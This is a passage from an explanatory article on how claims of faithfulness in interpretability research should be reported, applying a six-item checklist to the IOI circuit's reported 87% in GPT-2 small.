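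Standard headings do not remove the ambiguity, however. Barez and colleagues include under "attribution faithfulness" both the correlation between scores and intervention effects and counterfactual effect recovery, which is the share of a difference between two runs that patching some components restores. The SHAP study reports a correlation, and retention in the media-bias study is close to effect recovery. Both could appear in the same column of a comparison, although a correlation of 0.57 and a restored share of 57% measure different things. Barez and colleagues say that their formulas are not the only correct ones, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that the full protocol may require too many resources for large studies.

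### What a claim should state

Together, these overlapping proposals suggest six items that a claim of faithfulness should include. The table applies them to the best-known number in circuit analysis, the 87% reported for the IOI circuit.

| Item | What it should make clear | The IOI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Type of explanation | Scores, words or components, and of which model | A circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, with all MLPs left running |
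| What it asserts | That the parts are needed, that they are enough, that scores predict changes, or that the steps match | The heads are enough for most of the model's performance on the task |
| Reference value | What replaces the removed parts | Each other head's average output on prompts from the same template with three unrelated names |
| Inputs covered | Which inputs, and whether the result is an average | An average over generated prompts from 15 templates |
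| Metric | The exact quantity and which direction is better | The logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, as a share of the model's own; 100% is a perfect match |
| Comparison | What the score should be compared with | The full model's average of 3.56; a naive circuit that left out known parts came closer to it |

The comparison should also include the procedure when it can affect the result. For example, Sheng and Fu's overlap score depended heavily on how their program broke ties.

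A rationale researcher can't learn from this claim which words the model's prediction depended on, and someone who wants a complete circuit still has to check the knockout tests. But when the claim includes all six items, neither has a reason to dispute the 87%.
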